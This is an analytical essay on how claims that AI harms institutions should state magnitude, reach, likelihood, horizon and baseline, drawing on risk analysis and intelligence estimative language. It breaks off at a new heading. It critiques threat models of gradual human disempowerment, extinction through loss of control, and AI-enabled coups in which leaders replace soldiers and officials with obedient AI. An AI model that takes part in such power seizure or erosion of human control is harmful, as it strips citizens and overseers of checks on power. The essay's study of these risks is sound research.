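# How Bad, How Widespread, How Likely: Stating the Risks AI Poses to Institutions

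## What does a claim that AI harms an institution need to say?

Researchers, lawyers and journalists often warn that artificial intelligence (AI) will damage the institutions on which public life depends, such as courts, universities, the press and elections. A warning of this kind is a risk claim: a statement that some harm may happen. Risk claims differ a great deal in how much they commit their authors to. A reader might meet either of these:

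- AI is likely to undermine the courts.
- There is a 15 per cent chance that by the end of 2031 at least 100 of the country's 400 trial courts will make twice as many legal errors, for two years or longer, as they would have made without AI drafting tools.

The country and the numbers are only illustrative. A reader learns from the longer sentence how bad the damage would be, how many courts it would affect and out of how many, how probable it is, by when, and compared with what. The short sentence leaves all of this open. It could describe a future in which a few judges cite precedents that a chatbot made up, or one in which a whole judiciary loses its independence. The word "likely" narrows things down less than it seems to, because readers attach very different probabilities to it. The short sentence would be little help to a justice ministry choosing between a training course for clerks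 and a redesign of the appeal system.

No one could show that the short sentence was wrong, either. To check the longer one, someone could count the errors in the 400 courts in January 2032, although working out what would have happened without the tools would require a comparison with courts that never used them. Being easier to check doesn't make the longer sentence truer. The 15 per cent may be made up, but readers can dispute it because it is stated.

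### Institutions and organisations

"The courts" can mean either a set of bodies with judges, clerks and budgets, or the practice of settling disputes by law. The economic historian Douglass North (1993), in his Nobel lecture *Economic Performance through Time*, separated the two by calling institutions the rules of the game and organisations the players. Institutions include formal rules, such as statutes and constitutions, informal rules, such as norms of behaviour and codes of conduct, and the way people enforce them. Organisations are groups of people with a common purpose. On this usage, law and higher education are institutions, while courts and universities are organisations. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) argues that AI is likely to destroy civic institutions. In North's terms this is a claim about rules and norms, so counting open courthouses would not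 settle it.

An organisation can collapse while the institution it belongs to survives. If a court closes after a bribery scandal, neighbouring courts hear its cases under the same law, and prosecuting the judges may even strengthen the norm they broke. If a university goes bankrupt, its students transfer and their credits still count.

An institution can also be damaged while its organisations look healthy by their own accounts. Every court might stay open and clear more cases than before while litigants stop expecting that a judge has read the file. Universities might enrol as many students as ever while employers stop treating a degree as evidence that its holder learned something.

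Formal rules and informal constraints also differ in how quickly they can be repaired. In *The Contribution of the New Institutional Economics*, a lecture for the United Nations research institute UNU-WIDER, North said that governments can change formal rules overnight, but informal constraints change very slowly. A parliament can reopen a closed court with one vote, but it has no comparable way to restore judges' habit of careful reading or the public's belief that judges read carefully.

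Organisations and institutions affect each other, and North thought their interaction drives institutional change. If enough courts fail for long enough, law fails too. So a claim about organisations can support a claim about an institution, provided the author says how many organisations would have to fail, and in what way, before the shared rules failed.

### What can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be?

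Engineers who assess dangerous technology had trouble with loose wording long before people who write about AI did. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, appointed a committee to define "risk". The committee gave up after four years and suggested that each author explain what they meant by the word.

Kaplan had already offered a definition with a colleague. For Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer forms a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

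R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

The damage in a triplet can have several components. Kaplan's later example was a fire or explosion with a probability of 0.01 per cent, which would cost $100,000 and cause two injuries, some environmental trouble and a loss of reputation. The damage can also change over time, and the analyst may be unsure of its size.

Safety standards put the three questions into one phrase. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity ...". The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same wording (European Commission, *Article 3*).

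This formula suits institutions better than the guide's definition of harm does. ISO/IEC define harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. A court that stops giving honest reasons for its judgments causes none of these, so an author who uses the definition has to add institutional damage to it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the guide as covering harm to people, society and infrastructure, which is a broader reading than the guide's definition supports.

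ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Institutions have objectives, but the standard is meant for organisations managing their own affairs, and it counts unexpected good outcomes as well as harms. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard aside because the risks of advanced AI fall on society at large and not only on the developer. For example, a company could meet all its objectives while its product weakened the courts.

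### Why reach needs its own number

Probability and severity are not enough to describe a harm to an institution that consists of many organisations. A country's legal system, for example, has hundreds of courts, and "severity" mixes up how badly each court suffers with how many suffer. A harm's magnitude is the damage to an affected institution or organisation, and its reach is how many are affected, out of the total.

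Suppose each of the 400 trial courts decides 2,500 cases a year and gets 50 of them (2 per cent) wrong. In one future, a single court relies on a faulty AI system and wrongly decides 2,000 cases that it would otherwise have decided correctly. In another, every court gets five more cases wrong. There are 2,000 extra errors in both futures.

The ruined court is easy to notice. A ministry can suspend it, send its cases to the other 399 courts and reopen the bad judgments. If all 400 courts each make five more errors a year, no unaffected court remains to take over. None of them looks unusual either, because chance alone typically moves a court's yearly total by about seven errors in either direction. Pooled records would expose the problem, because the national total would rise from 20,000 to 22,000, while chance explains swings of only about 140. This assumes that errors are independent of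 one another and that somebody audits every judgment, which would be expensive. The remedy would probably be a new rule on how judges may use the tool, since there is no single culprit to discipline.

Kaplan and Garrick's table for a train carrying spent nuclear fuel also separates how badly people are harmed from how many are harmed. It gives the probability, per shipment, that at least a certain number of people each receive at least a certain dose of radiation. The probability is about 1.7 in a million that one or more people receive at least a million millirem, a fatal dose. It is about 6 in a million that 100,000 or more people receive at least ten millirem, roughly a chest X-ray each. Multiplying people by dose gives a million in both cases, but an emergency planner would treat them differently.

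Other fields have made the split independently. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described risks by scope (the size of the group at risk), intensity (how badly each member would fare) and probability. The commentary on the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*, judges the severity of an abuse by its scale, scope and "irremediable character". The OECD's article on AI incidents, *Name it to tame it*, treats scope and geographic scale as dimensions of harm alongside severity.

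The human-rights test also covers whether anyone can undo the damage. Reversibility is part of magnitude, and so is duration, since a court that errs for a month and recovers is harmed less than one that errs at the same rate for ten years. The European Parliament's negotiating draft of the AI Act, hosted by Digital Policy Alert, included duration in its definition of "significant risk", along with severity, intensity, probability and the people affected. The Act in force defines "risk" but not "significant risk".

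### The parts of a complete claim

Putting these pieces together gives eight parts. The longer of the two opening sentences contains six of them.

| Part | Question it answers | In the trial-court claim |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Which rules and norms suffer, and through which organisations? | Law, through one country's trial courts |
| Magnitude | How bad is the damage, how long does it last, and can anyone undo it? | Twice as many legal errors for two years or longer; nothing on repair |
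| Reach | How many, out of how many? | At least 100 of 400 courts |
| Likelihood | How probable is it? | 15 per cent |
| Horizon | By when? | The end of 2031 |
| Baseline | Compared with what? | The errors the same courts would have made without AI drafting tools |
| Causal path | By which steps does AI produce the harm? | Missing |
| Confidence | How sure is the author of the numbers, and on what evidence? | Missing |

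A likelihood has no definite meaning without a time frame. Paté-Cornell (2025), a risk analyst, describes risk in its simplest form as the probability that a system fails in a given time frame. A harm with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, independently of other years, has about a 10 per cent chance of happening within five years and a 45 per cent chance within thirty. Two authors could therefore agree completely about the risk but quote 10 and 45 per cent because they are using different time frames.

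To set a baseline, Kaplan advised beginning any assessment by writing down what happens if everything goes to plan. For institutions, that plan can describe something better than what existed before AI, because courts already had backlogs and made errors. It is usually fairer to compare with what would have happened without the AI in question, which may differ from the present. Suppose a court makes 50 errors a year today, and rising caseloads would have raised this to 60 by 2031 without AI. If the court makes 100 errors in 2031 with AI, then AI accounts for 40 of them, not the 50 added since today.

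The causal path ties the harm to AI. In the trial courts, for example, judges might let a tool write first drafts, check those drafts less carefully as caseloads grow, and so issue final judgments that contain false statements of law. Stating these steps lets a critic dispute any one of them and helps a ministry see where to intervene. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios need estimates to support trade-offs, and that estimates alone don't give a comprehensive picture of the risk. They also warn against treating a model's test scores as risk estimates. A high score for legal drafting is one input to such an estimate, but it doesn't show how many judges would stop checking the drafts.

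One scenario never covers everything that could go wrong. Critics of nuclear safety studies worried most about the accidents nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an "other" category to the list of scenarios and giving it a probability, based partly on the fact that nothing in it had happened yet. That evidence is weak for a young technology, which has had little time for such events to occur, so the category should keep a fair share of the probability.

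Stating confidence adds information, even though a probability already expresses how sure someone is. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that asking "How confident are you in your state of confidence?" seems unanswerable as it stands, but they thought there was a sensible question behind it. They proposed imagining that the same course of action is taken many times and recording how often the harm follows. That frequency would be a definite number, and although nobody knows it, an author can say how probable its different values are. The trial-court claim might then add that the harm would follow in about 15 runs out of 100, and that the author is 90 per cent sure it would follow in no more than 30. Another author could also arrive at 15 per cent but allow for anything up to 60. The two would make the same bet today, but a good new study ought to change the second author's estimate much more.

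Few authors will be able to give numbers for all eight parts, and readers can mistake a made-up figure for a measurement. Touzet and colleagues accept that some risks suit numbers while others call for descriptive categories. An author who cannot estimate a harm's reach can still write that it is unknown. That is more useful than a sentence such as "AI will undermine the courts", because readers may not notice that it leaves out reach.

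### Expected harm

Once a claim has numbers, it is tempting to boil them down to one. Expected harm is the usual way to do this: multiply the damage in each scenario by its probability, then add up the results. Take two risks from AI tools in the courts, with damage measured in wrong judgments:

- Risk A: 50% chance × 200 wrong judgments = 100 expected wrong judgments
- Risk B: 0.1% chance × 100,000 wrong judgments = 100 expected wrong judgments

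Risks A and B have the same expected harm but differ greatly in likelihood and severity. Risk A has an even chance of happening, and an appeal court could deal with the problem within a year. Risk B will almost certainly never happen, but if it did, the appeal system would probably stop working and many of the judgments might never be corrected. Sensible preparation for A is some spare appeal capacity, while for B it is more likely to be a limit on how many courts may depend on one product, or a way to switch that product off.

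Kaplan and Garrick had cases like this in mind when they objected to the saying that risk is probability times consequence. They preferred "probability *and* consequence". When there are many scenarios, they wanted the analyst to show a curve of the probability of damage at or above each level, because an average doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare enormous ones.

An average can also hide a harm's reach. Suppose a country has 400 trial courts, and an author writes that AI tools have a 10 per cent chance of corrupting a trial court's work. If the courts buy different tools and fail independently, about 40 of them will fail, and the number will almost certainly lie between 20 and 60. If they all buy the same tool and it either works everywhere or fails everywhere, there is a 90 per cent chance that no court fails and a 10 per cent chance that all 400 do. The expected number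 of failures is 40 in both cases, and the author's sentence is true of both, so readers can't tell from it whether the country risks losing all its trial courts at once.

Expected harm is useful to someone who has a fixed budget and fifty risks to rank, because ranking them requires a common scale. Kaplan and Garrick showed how to reduce a risk curve to a single figure, but cautioned that this loses a great deal of information. They also denied that any such figure could make a risk acceptable by itself, since people accept risks only for the benefits that come with them, and only when there is no safer way to get the same benefits. A hundred expected wrong judgments might be acceptable from a tool that cleared a backlog of 50,000 cases, unless the country could afford to hire enough judges to clear it with fewer errors.

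## How do well-known threat models state size, spread and probability?

Most serious warnings about AI and institutions rest on a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and to whom. Three well-known ones describe AI wearing down civic institutions from within, AI making people unnecessary to the economy and the state, and a small group using AI to seize a government. All three describe the causal path most carefully. They state size, spread and probability mainly in words, and the wording is not always consistent within a single paper.

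### How AI could wear down civic institutions

Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, think an institution depends on expertise that experienced people pass on to newcomers, a hierarchy in which somebody answers for each decision, and enough contact for people to trust one another and argue productively. They think the "affordances" of AI systems, the uses that a system's design invites, damage all three.

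AI starts to damage expertise when its output looks good enough to replace skilled work. Managers short of money replace staff, the remaining staff practise less, and nobody trains a successor. Somebody also has to find and fix the AI's mistakes. AI harms decision-making too. If an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, the patient may learn only that the cost has gone up, with no stated reason to contest. And software can't do what the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did when he disobeyed orders and declined to report a missile attack that turned out to be a system error. Finally, AI isolates people, because those who turn to agreeable chatbots for advice and company get less practice at dealing with people who disagree with them.

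To show what this could mean for law, Hartzog and Silbey imagine a judge who imposes an unusually long sentence and explains that an AI system calculated the optimal term in a reliable but unknowable way. The defendant can't challenge the reasoning, because nobody knows it. Other defendants can't predict whether the system would treat them the same way. Giving reasons is a large part of a court's role, and the court would have stopped doing it even if the sentence were sensible.

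The paper cites a survey in which 54 per cent of people who received shoddy AI-generated work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less creative, and 42 per cent as less trustworthy. In another, half of students felt less connected to their teachers when they used AI in class. These figures describe effects near the start of the causal path. Many steps lie between a student feeling distant from a teacher and the end of higher education, and the paper gives no numbers for them. A footnote about an algorithm that falsely accused 30,000 Dutch parents of welfare fraud comes closer to institutional damage, but a reader would also need to know how many parents the system assessed and how many of them human officials would have wrongly accused.

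### "Likely to destroy" and "a death sentence"

Hartzog and Silbey's abstract calls AI systems "likely to destroy" civic institutions and, a few sentences later, "a death sentence" for them. Both phrases remain in the version that the *UC Law Journal* published in 2026. They imply different probabilities, because something likely may still not happen, while a death sentence suggests that only the date is uncertain. In the body of the January 2026 draft, institutions also become "ossified and delegitimized", or so vulnerable that their demise is "inevitable". Ossification is less severe than destruction, since an ossified university still exists and might recover under a better president.

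Hartzog and Silbey also vary the conditions under which they expect harm. In their conclusion, they write about AI that institutions have "fully embraced" and adopted indiscriminately, without rules to restrain it. Earlier they write that AI will do substantial harm "even in its most optimal deployments". A ministry would need to know which claim they mean, because a court that buys a good search tool for its clerks has little to fear under the narrower claim but has already begun to decline under the broader one.

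Hartzog and Silbey come close to a measurement once, when they write that deploying AI inside an institution immediately gives that institution a "half-life", which in physics is the time it takes for half of something to decay. If a court's independence had a half-life of five years, a quarter of it would be left after ten years. If the half-life were a hundred years, 93 per cent would be left. Hartzog and Silbey don't give a number of years or explain what would halve. Their draft contains no probability, no date and no estimate of what share of courts, universities or newspapers would fail.

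Their argument also seems hard to refute with evidence about AI's accuracy. They argue that AI harms an institution whether it is right or wrong, because people lose skills and standing when it is right, and the institution has to make up for its failures when it is wrong. This could be true, and it has the merit of not depending on how good the next model is. But any test has to measure something other than AI's accuracy, such as whether judges who use drafting tools for five years get worse at finding errors in a draft, compared with judges who don't.

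Readers have also disagreed about which technology the claim covers. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the paper but hoped Hartzog and Silbey would add "Generative" to the title, since he took their critique to be about current approaches and not every possible kind of AI. That would make the claim more precise, but it would leave out predictive systems such as facial recognition, which the paper expressly includes. Some of its strongest legal examples, such as software that informs bail and sentencing, are also predictive.

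Their remedies suit a less severe problem than their title describes. They recommend tackling inequality, reforming elections, acting locally, and banning particular practices such as facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data. If AI were fatal to institutions even in its best deployments, the obvious remedy would be to keep it out of courts and universities. Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed this mismatch, along with the case for tools built for a particular institution, in *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, a podcast episode for the legal site Lawfare. If a purpose-built tool can be safe, then the claim is about how institutions adopt AI, and any statement of how likely the harm is should specify the kind of adoption it assumes.

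### Destroyed compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objected in the abstract of his response, reproduced in the post *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* on the legal blog Indisputably, that the paper never states the baseline for its claim that AI destroys institutions. He suspects that the baseline is institutions as they ought to be, where universities pursue free inquiry and the law holds the powerful to account. Actual institutions often do neither, and AI might reduce some of their failings.

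The same AI system can honestly be reported as a benefit or a harm, depending on the baseline. In an invented example, 1,000 tenants with a valid defence face eviction, and only 100 of them have a lawyer. A lawyer gets the defence across to the judge in 80 per cent of cases, a chatbot in 50 per cent, and a tenant alone in 20 per cent. Today, 260 tenants succeed. If everyone relied on the chatbot, 500 would, and if everyone had a lawyer, 800 would. The chatbot therefore adds 240 successful defences compared with today, but falls 300 short of the ideal, in which every tenant has a lawyer.

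Hartzog and Silbey partly answer this. They admit that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time" and, in a footnote, that removing AI wouldn't necessarily fix them, but they claim that adding it makes them worse. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review recent work, thinks Perlman's question somewhat misses the point because it treats institutions as producers of outputs. Counting successful defences won't show whether judges still give reasons that losing tenants can accept. That seems right, but it means we need a second measure, and we still need a baseline. One could count how many losing tenants understood why they lost, both before and after the chatbot was introduced.

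Horwitz also argues that the habits Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to destroy were already weakening. He gives the example of the *New York Times* in 2020, when news reporters revolted against the editor of the separate opinion pages and the publisher gave way to them. Hartzog and Silbey themselves draw on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who traced the decline of American community life back to the 1960s. So the trend was downward even without AI. Horwitz compares AI to an accelerant poured over a house that is already on fire. AI may be responsible for little of the total damage or for most of it, depending on how far the decline had gone and whether anyone was about to stop it.

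He also suggests that the two sides follow different rules for making decisions. Perlman wants ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which sorts AI tools by their expected gains and losses. Hartzog and Silbey can be read as taking a precautionary approach, which holds that a society should act against a catastrophic and irreversible harm without waiting to learn how probable it is. This is the most generous reading of "death sentence", and it explains why they might not see a need to give a probability.

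A precautionary argument still has to establish magnitude, because it can skip estimating likelihood only by showing that the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible. North's point that informal norms change slowly gives some support for irreversibility. But Hartzog and Silbey describe a case in which an institution defended itself. When companies selling legal databases offered law schools discounts in return for training students on their products, legal academics responded by building free public databases. Precaution also does harm. In the example above, a court system that banned chatbots to protect itself would leave 240 more tenants without a successful defence, and evictions are hard to reverse too.

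### What happens when institutions stop needing people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the argument that economies and states have served people because they have needed to. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and for more than a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting, but much of their influence is unintentional, because a system stops working if it neglects the people it depends on.

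AI could remove that dependence. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human analysts may fall behind its rivals. Each decision to replace people makes sense to whoever takes it. As wages shrink, people have less money to spend and lose the power to withhold their work. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

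Kulveit and colleagues think that using one system to correct another, for example by having the state tax AI profits and share them out, may only move the problem from one system to the other. Citizens who live on state payments would depend on the state's goodwill, while the state would no longer depend on their work, which would give it economic leverage over them. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

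The best historical evidence they offer is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so needs less from its citizens. Such states can become less answerable to the public. This supports the direction of the predicted effect but is weaker evidence of its size, because even an oil-rich autocracy needs people to staff its police and army. The authors admit that nobody has ever seen a society that didn't rely on human participation, so we can't use past cases to work out how often such a society turns against its people.

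Kulveit and colleagues are more specific about magnitude than Hartzog and Silbey, because they separate two levels of harm. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than today, with good public services, while their share of influence over the economy and the state shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because a state that no longer depends on them has stopped protecting them. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss, since output could be growing and crime falling. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking other measures, such as AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws. They do not specify which values would indicate that people had lost too much.

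The paper says that gradual AI progress poses a "substantial risk" of human disempowerment, and that this "could plausibly" lead to human extinction or something similar. A reader who takes the first phrase to mean a 20 per cent chance of disempowerment, and the second a 10 per cent chance of extinction if that happens, would infer a 2 per cent chance of extinction by this route. A reader who takes both to mean 50 per cent would infer 25 per cent. Both readings fit the wording, and it would take experiments to find out how people actually interpret such phrases. The paper's summary calls the disempowerment "eventual" and "global and permanent", which specifies its reach and reversibility but not its date. Neither the summary nor the conclusion gives a probability or a year.

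In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose work Kulveit and colleagues survey, wrote that he saw an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do) in a way that ends in extinction. He placed 80 per cent of that probability, or 40 percentage points, between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. His two sentences give the risk's size, spread, probability and timing. The passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote also names a causal path, the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people, but it doesn't explain why the figure is 50 per cent rather than 5. A sceptic can easily measure how far their own estimate is from his, but will still want his reasons.

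The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed a related model, which she calls accumulative risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises it as lesser harms that build up alongside one another: manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Together they make society less resilient, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. A regulator who rates risks one at a time might reasonably score each of these harms as moderate and miss the severe risk they create in combination. Estimating the probability of collapse would require estimating how much each harm worsens the others, as well as how likely each is by itself.

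### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both gradual models describe society as too passive. They include feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies turning wealth into political influence, but leave out feedback that slows things down, as when people notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Film and television writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection against AI. Jedlička adds that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled, and so may be better able to organise than the textile workers were.

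Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate to resist. They answer that people might fail to, because pressure in one system spills over into the others and because AI-assisted policing could stop protests early. The disagreement is therefore about whether opposition becomes effective before the means of suppressing it do. The nineteenth-century cases don't settle this, because the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect and employers then still needed workers.

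Jedlička also disputes how widespread disempowerment would be. He expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results in the European Union, China and the United States, because their laws, labour markets and politics differ. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three has a 50 per cent chance of ending up with a disempowered population. The chance that it happens in all three is 12.5 per cent if their outcomes are independent, and 50 per cent if all three always share the same outcome. Kulveit and colleagues have reason to expect a figure closer to 50 per cent, since they think countries that hold back will lose power to those that don't. Whether disempowerment would be "global" depends heavily on the strength of that competition, which neither side estimates.

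Like its target, Jedlička's critique gives no probability or period. He calls the forecasts "rather unlikely", but a "substantial risk" of 15 per cent is also rather unlikely to happen, so a reader can't tell how far he is from Kulveit and colleagues. Part of his argument is that the future won't unfold exactly as the scenarios describe, which is true of almost any detailed scenario. The chance of reaching the same outcome by any route, including one with strikes and revolts, matters more. He concedes that suppressed uprisings can strengthen those in power, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before an eruption. His mechanisms are a good reason to widen the range of possible outcomes, but it is less clear that they make the worst ones less likely.

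### What counts as an AI-enabled coup?

In both the coup model and gradual disempowerment, the danger comes from AI replacing people whose cooperation rulers have needed. In a coup, however, particular people set out to take power. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, wrote the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, and explained its argument in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He distinguishes military coups, in which part of the armed forces abruptly and illegally removes a government, from executive coups, in which a sitting head of state dismantles the checks on their power.

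Davidson thinks AI could help with an executive coup in two ways. First, a leader with exclusive access to powerful systems would have an advantage over courts, legislatures and political opponents. Second, a leader who can replace officials and soldiers with AI no longer has to persuade them. At present, a would-be autocrat needs the cooperation of thousands of people, many of whom have scruples or are loyal to the constitution. Davidson thinks the US military's commitment to the law makes it very hard to get its help with a coup. Robots built to simply follow the head of state's orders would have no such commitment, and he thinks current law might allow somebody to build them.

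The victim in this model is the constitutional order of one country, which is clearer than the victims in the other models. Even a small plot would affect everyone in the country, because they would all live under the new regime. Davidson describes mature democracies as fairly robust against military coups and less so against executive ones, which he calls rare but "not off the cards at all". His historical examples are Venezuela, a healthy democracy for decades that observers widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020, and Hungary, where a government removed checks on its power step by step.

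However, the base rate (the frequency of such events in the past) depends on how a coup is defined. Unlike a military coup, an executive coup doesn't usually have a date, and Davidson calls the concept much fuzzier because observers may agree only near the end that the old order has gone. An analyst who counts Hungary will get a higher base rate than one who counts only completed cases like Venezuela. Definitions affect forecasts too. Two people could expect identical events in a country over the next decade and still give different probabilities of a coup, because only one of them requires the last independent court to have lost its independence.

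Davidson thinks AI makes executive coups "a fair bit more plausible". This compares the risk with and without AI, so the phrase could describe either a low or a high risk. Suppose AI doubles the risk in 30 mature democracies over ten years, or 300 country-years. If the risk without AI is one coup per 1,000 country-years, the expected number rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and the most likely outcome is still no coups. If it is one per 100, the expected number rises from three to six.

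On severity, he notes that most past coups struck countries that were already badly governed, so they destroyed less than a coup in a working democracy would. An average over past coups would therefore understate what a country like the United States stands to lose. Past coups may also make recovery look easier than it would be. After one coup in Ghana, widespread discontent led the soldiers to return power to a more democratic government, because they couldn't run the country without everyone else. A regime that could automate the work of people who refused to cooperate might not face that pressure.

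### Is a causal argument useful without numbers?

A causal argument has to come before any estimate, because nobody can put a probability on a harm that hasn't been described. The argument can also be useful before there is an estimate. A chief judge who accepts that drafting tools erode skill can protect that skill by having junior clerks write some opinions unaided. If the extra training costs 2 million dollars a year and rebuilding the lost skill would cost 400 million, the training pays for itself by cutting the yearly chance of that loss by at least half a percentage point. The judge needs to know whether the mechanism is strong enough for the training to make that much difference, but not whether the chance is 5 per cent or 30.

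Leaving out a probability also has a more principled defence. Hartzog and Silbey draw on the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who use the term "radical uncertainty" for situations in which past data offer no reliable guide. A society that no longer needs human labour may well be one of them. If so, a figure such as 23 per cent would make a guess look precise, and might distract from considerations that are harder to count. Hartzog and Silbey make a similar complaint about AI itself, that its numerical certainty obscures moral choices, so it would be odd for them to invent a number of their own.

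Jedlička points out that a prediction can also defeat itself by mobilising people against it. This could happen to *How AI Destroys Institutions*, which Horwitz places in the "prophetic genre". If courts read the paper, restrict AI and survive, Hartzog and Silbey will have succeeded, though someone checking their prediction might judge it wrong. Writers can avoid this problem by stating what would happen if nobody responded. Hartzog and Silbey do so in their closing warning but not in their abstract.

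These are good reasons to publish a mechanism without a probability, but weaker reasons to write "likely to destroy", because those words make a claim about likelihood and magnitude without quantifying either. A mechanism often can't establish even the direction of the overall effect. AI may erode a judge's skill while helping tenants who have no lawyer, or weaken workers' bargaining power while provoking them to organise. In each case both mechanisms can be real, and the overall result depends on their relative strength. An author who has shown one mechanism can write that AI pushes institutions in a harmful direction, but has to compare that push with whatever opposes it before writing that they will end up harmed.

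The table shows how each model, or the passage discussed above, fills in five parts of a complete claim. All name what is at risk and describe a causal path.

| Threat model | Magnitude | Reach | Likelihood | Horizon | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and civic institutions (Hartzog and Silbey) | From "degrade" to "destroy" | Civic institutions in general; no share | "Likely", later "inevitable" | None; a "half-life" without a length | Unstated; seemingly institutions as they should be |
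| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Two levels, relative and absolute; permanent | All of humanity | "Substantial risk"; extinction "could plausibly" follow | "Eventual" | Today's systems, which depend on people |
| Gradual loss of control (Critch) | Extinction | All of humanity | 50 per cent, in addition to other risks | Mostly 2030 to 2040 | Other AI extinction risks, which the figure excludes |
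| AI-enabled coups (Davidson) | Loss of constitutional government; worse where democracy works well | One country at a time | Executive coups "a fair bit more plausible" than without AI | Depends on when AI can replace officials and soldiers | The historical record of coups |

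## What do readers understand by "likely", "serious" and "possible"?

Phrases like "substantial risk" caused confusion long before people used them about AI. In March 1951, American intelligence analysts concluded that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalled that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the wording, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

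Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 to about 80 per cent. This troubled him even more than the confusion at the State Department, since the board had worked on the text together. It was the office's 29th estimate, and he wondered whether the members had agreed only on the wording in the earlier ones too.

With a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, Kent drew up a table of odds. Their first version had 11 phrases, but they decided that intelligence data were too rough to support such fine distinctions. The second had five, with certainty and impossibility at either end:

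| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

There are gaps between the bands. A 15 per cent chance is too high for "almost certainly not" and too low for "probably not", which is awkward for anyone writing about harms that are improbable but worth preparing for.

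Kent kept "possible" out of the table. He wanted to reserve it for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. He also wanted to ban modifiers such as "serious" and "distinct".

Vague wording caused more trouble in 1961. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave Cuban exiles about a 30 per cent chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable and authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion.

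### The words that intelligence staff agreed on

David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the US government. For each of 41 expressions, respondents chose a probability from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, or marked the expression as unsuitable for a number. Sixteen expressions met Wark's threshold for agreement, which was that at least 70 per cent of respondents came within ten points of the most common answer.

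| Expression | Most common answer (analysts / policy officers) | Share within ten points (analysts / policy officers) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 / 90 | 99% / 94% |
| Probably | 75 / 70 | 90% / 86% |
| Likely (analysts only) | 70 | 83% |
| Unlikely | 20 / 20 | 80% / 79% |
| Might | 50 / 50 | 66% / 59% |
| Could | 50 / 50 | 60% / 56% |
| Possibly | 50 / 50 | 53% / 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 / 70 | 49% / 55% |

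These analysts agreed fairly well on "likely", which most of them would have taken to mean between 60 and 80 per cent. But they worked in one profession in one country, and people who write about AI and the courts have a much more varied audience. "Serious possibility" still caused confusion. The analysts' answers had two peaks, and the policy officers' most common answer was 70 per cent, although Kent's contacts at the State Department had read the phrase as far below 65.

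The figure of 50 for "possibly" is less informative than it looks. When respondents marked several neighbouring figures, Wark recorded the average. He therefore recorded 50 both for somebody who thought, as Kent did, that "possible" covers everything from 10 to 90 per cent and for somebody who meant even odds.

### Climate reports and the pull towards 50 per cent

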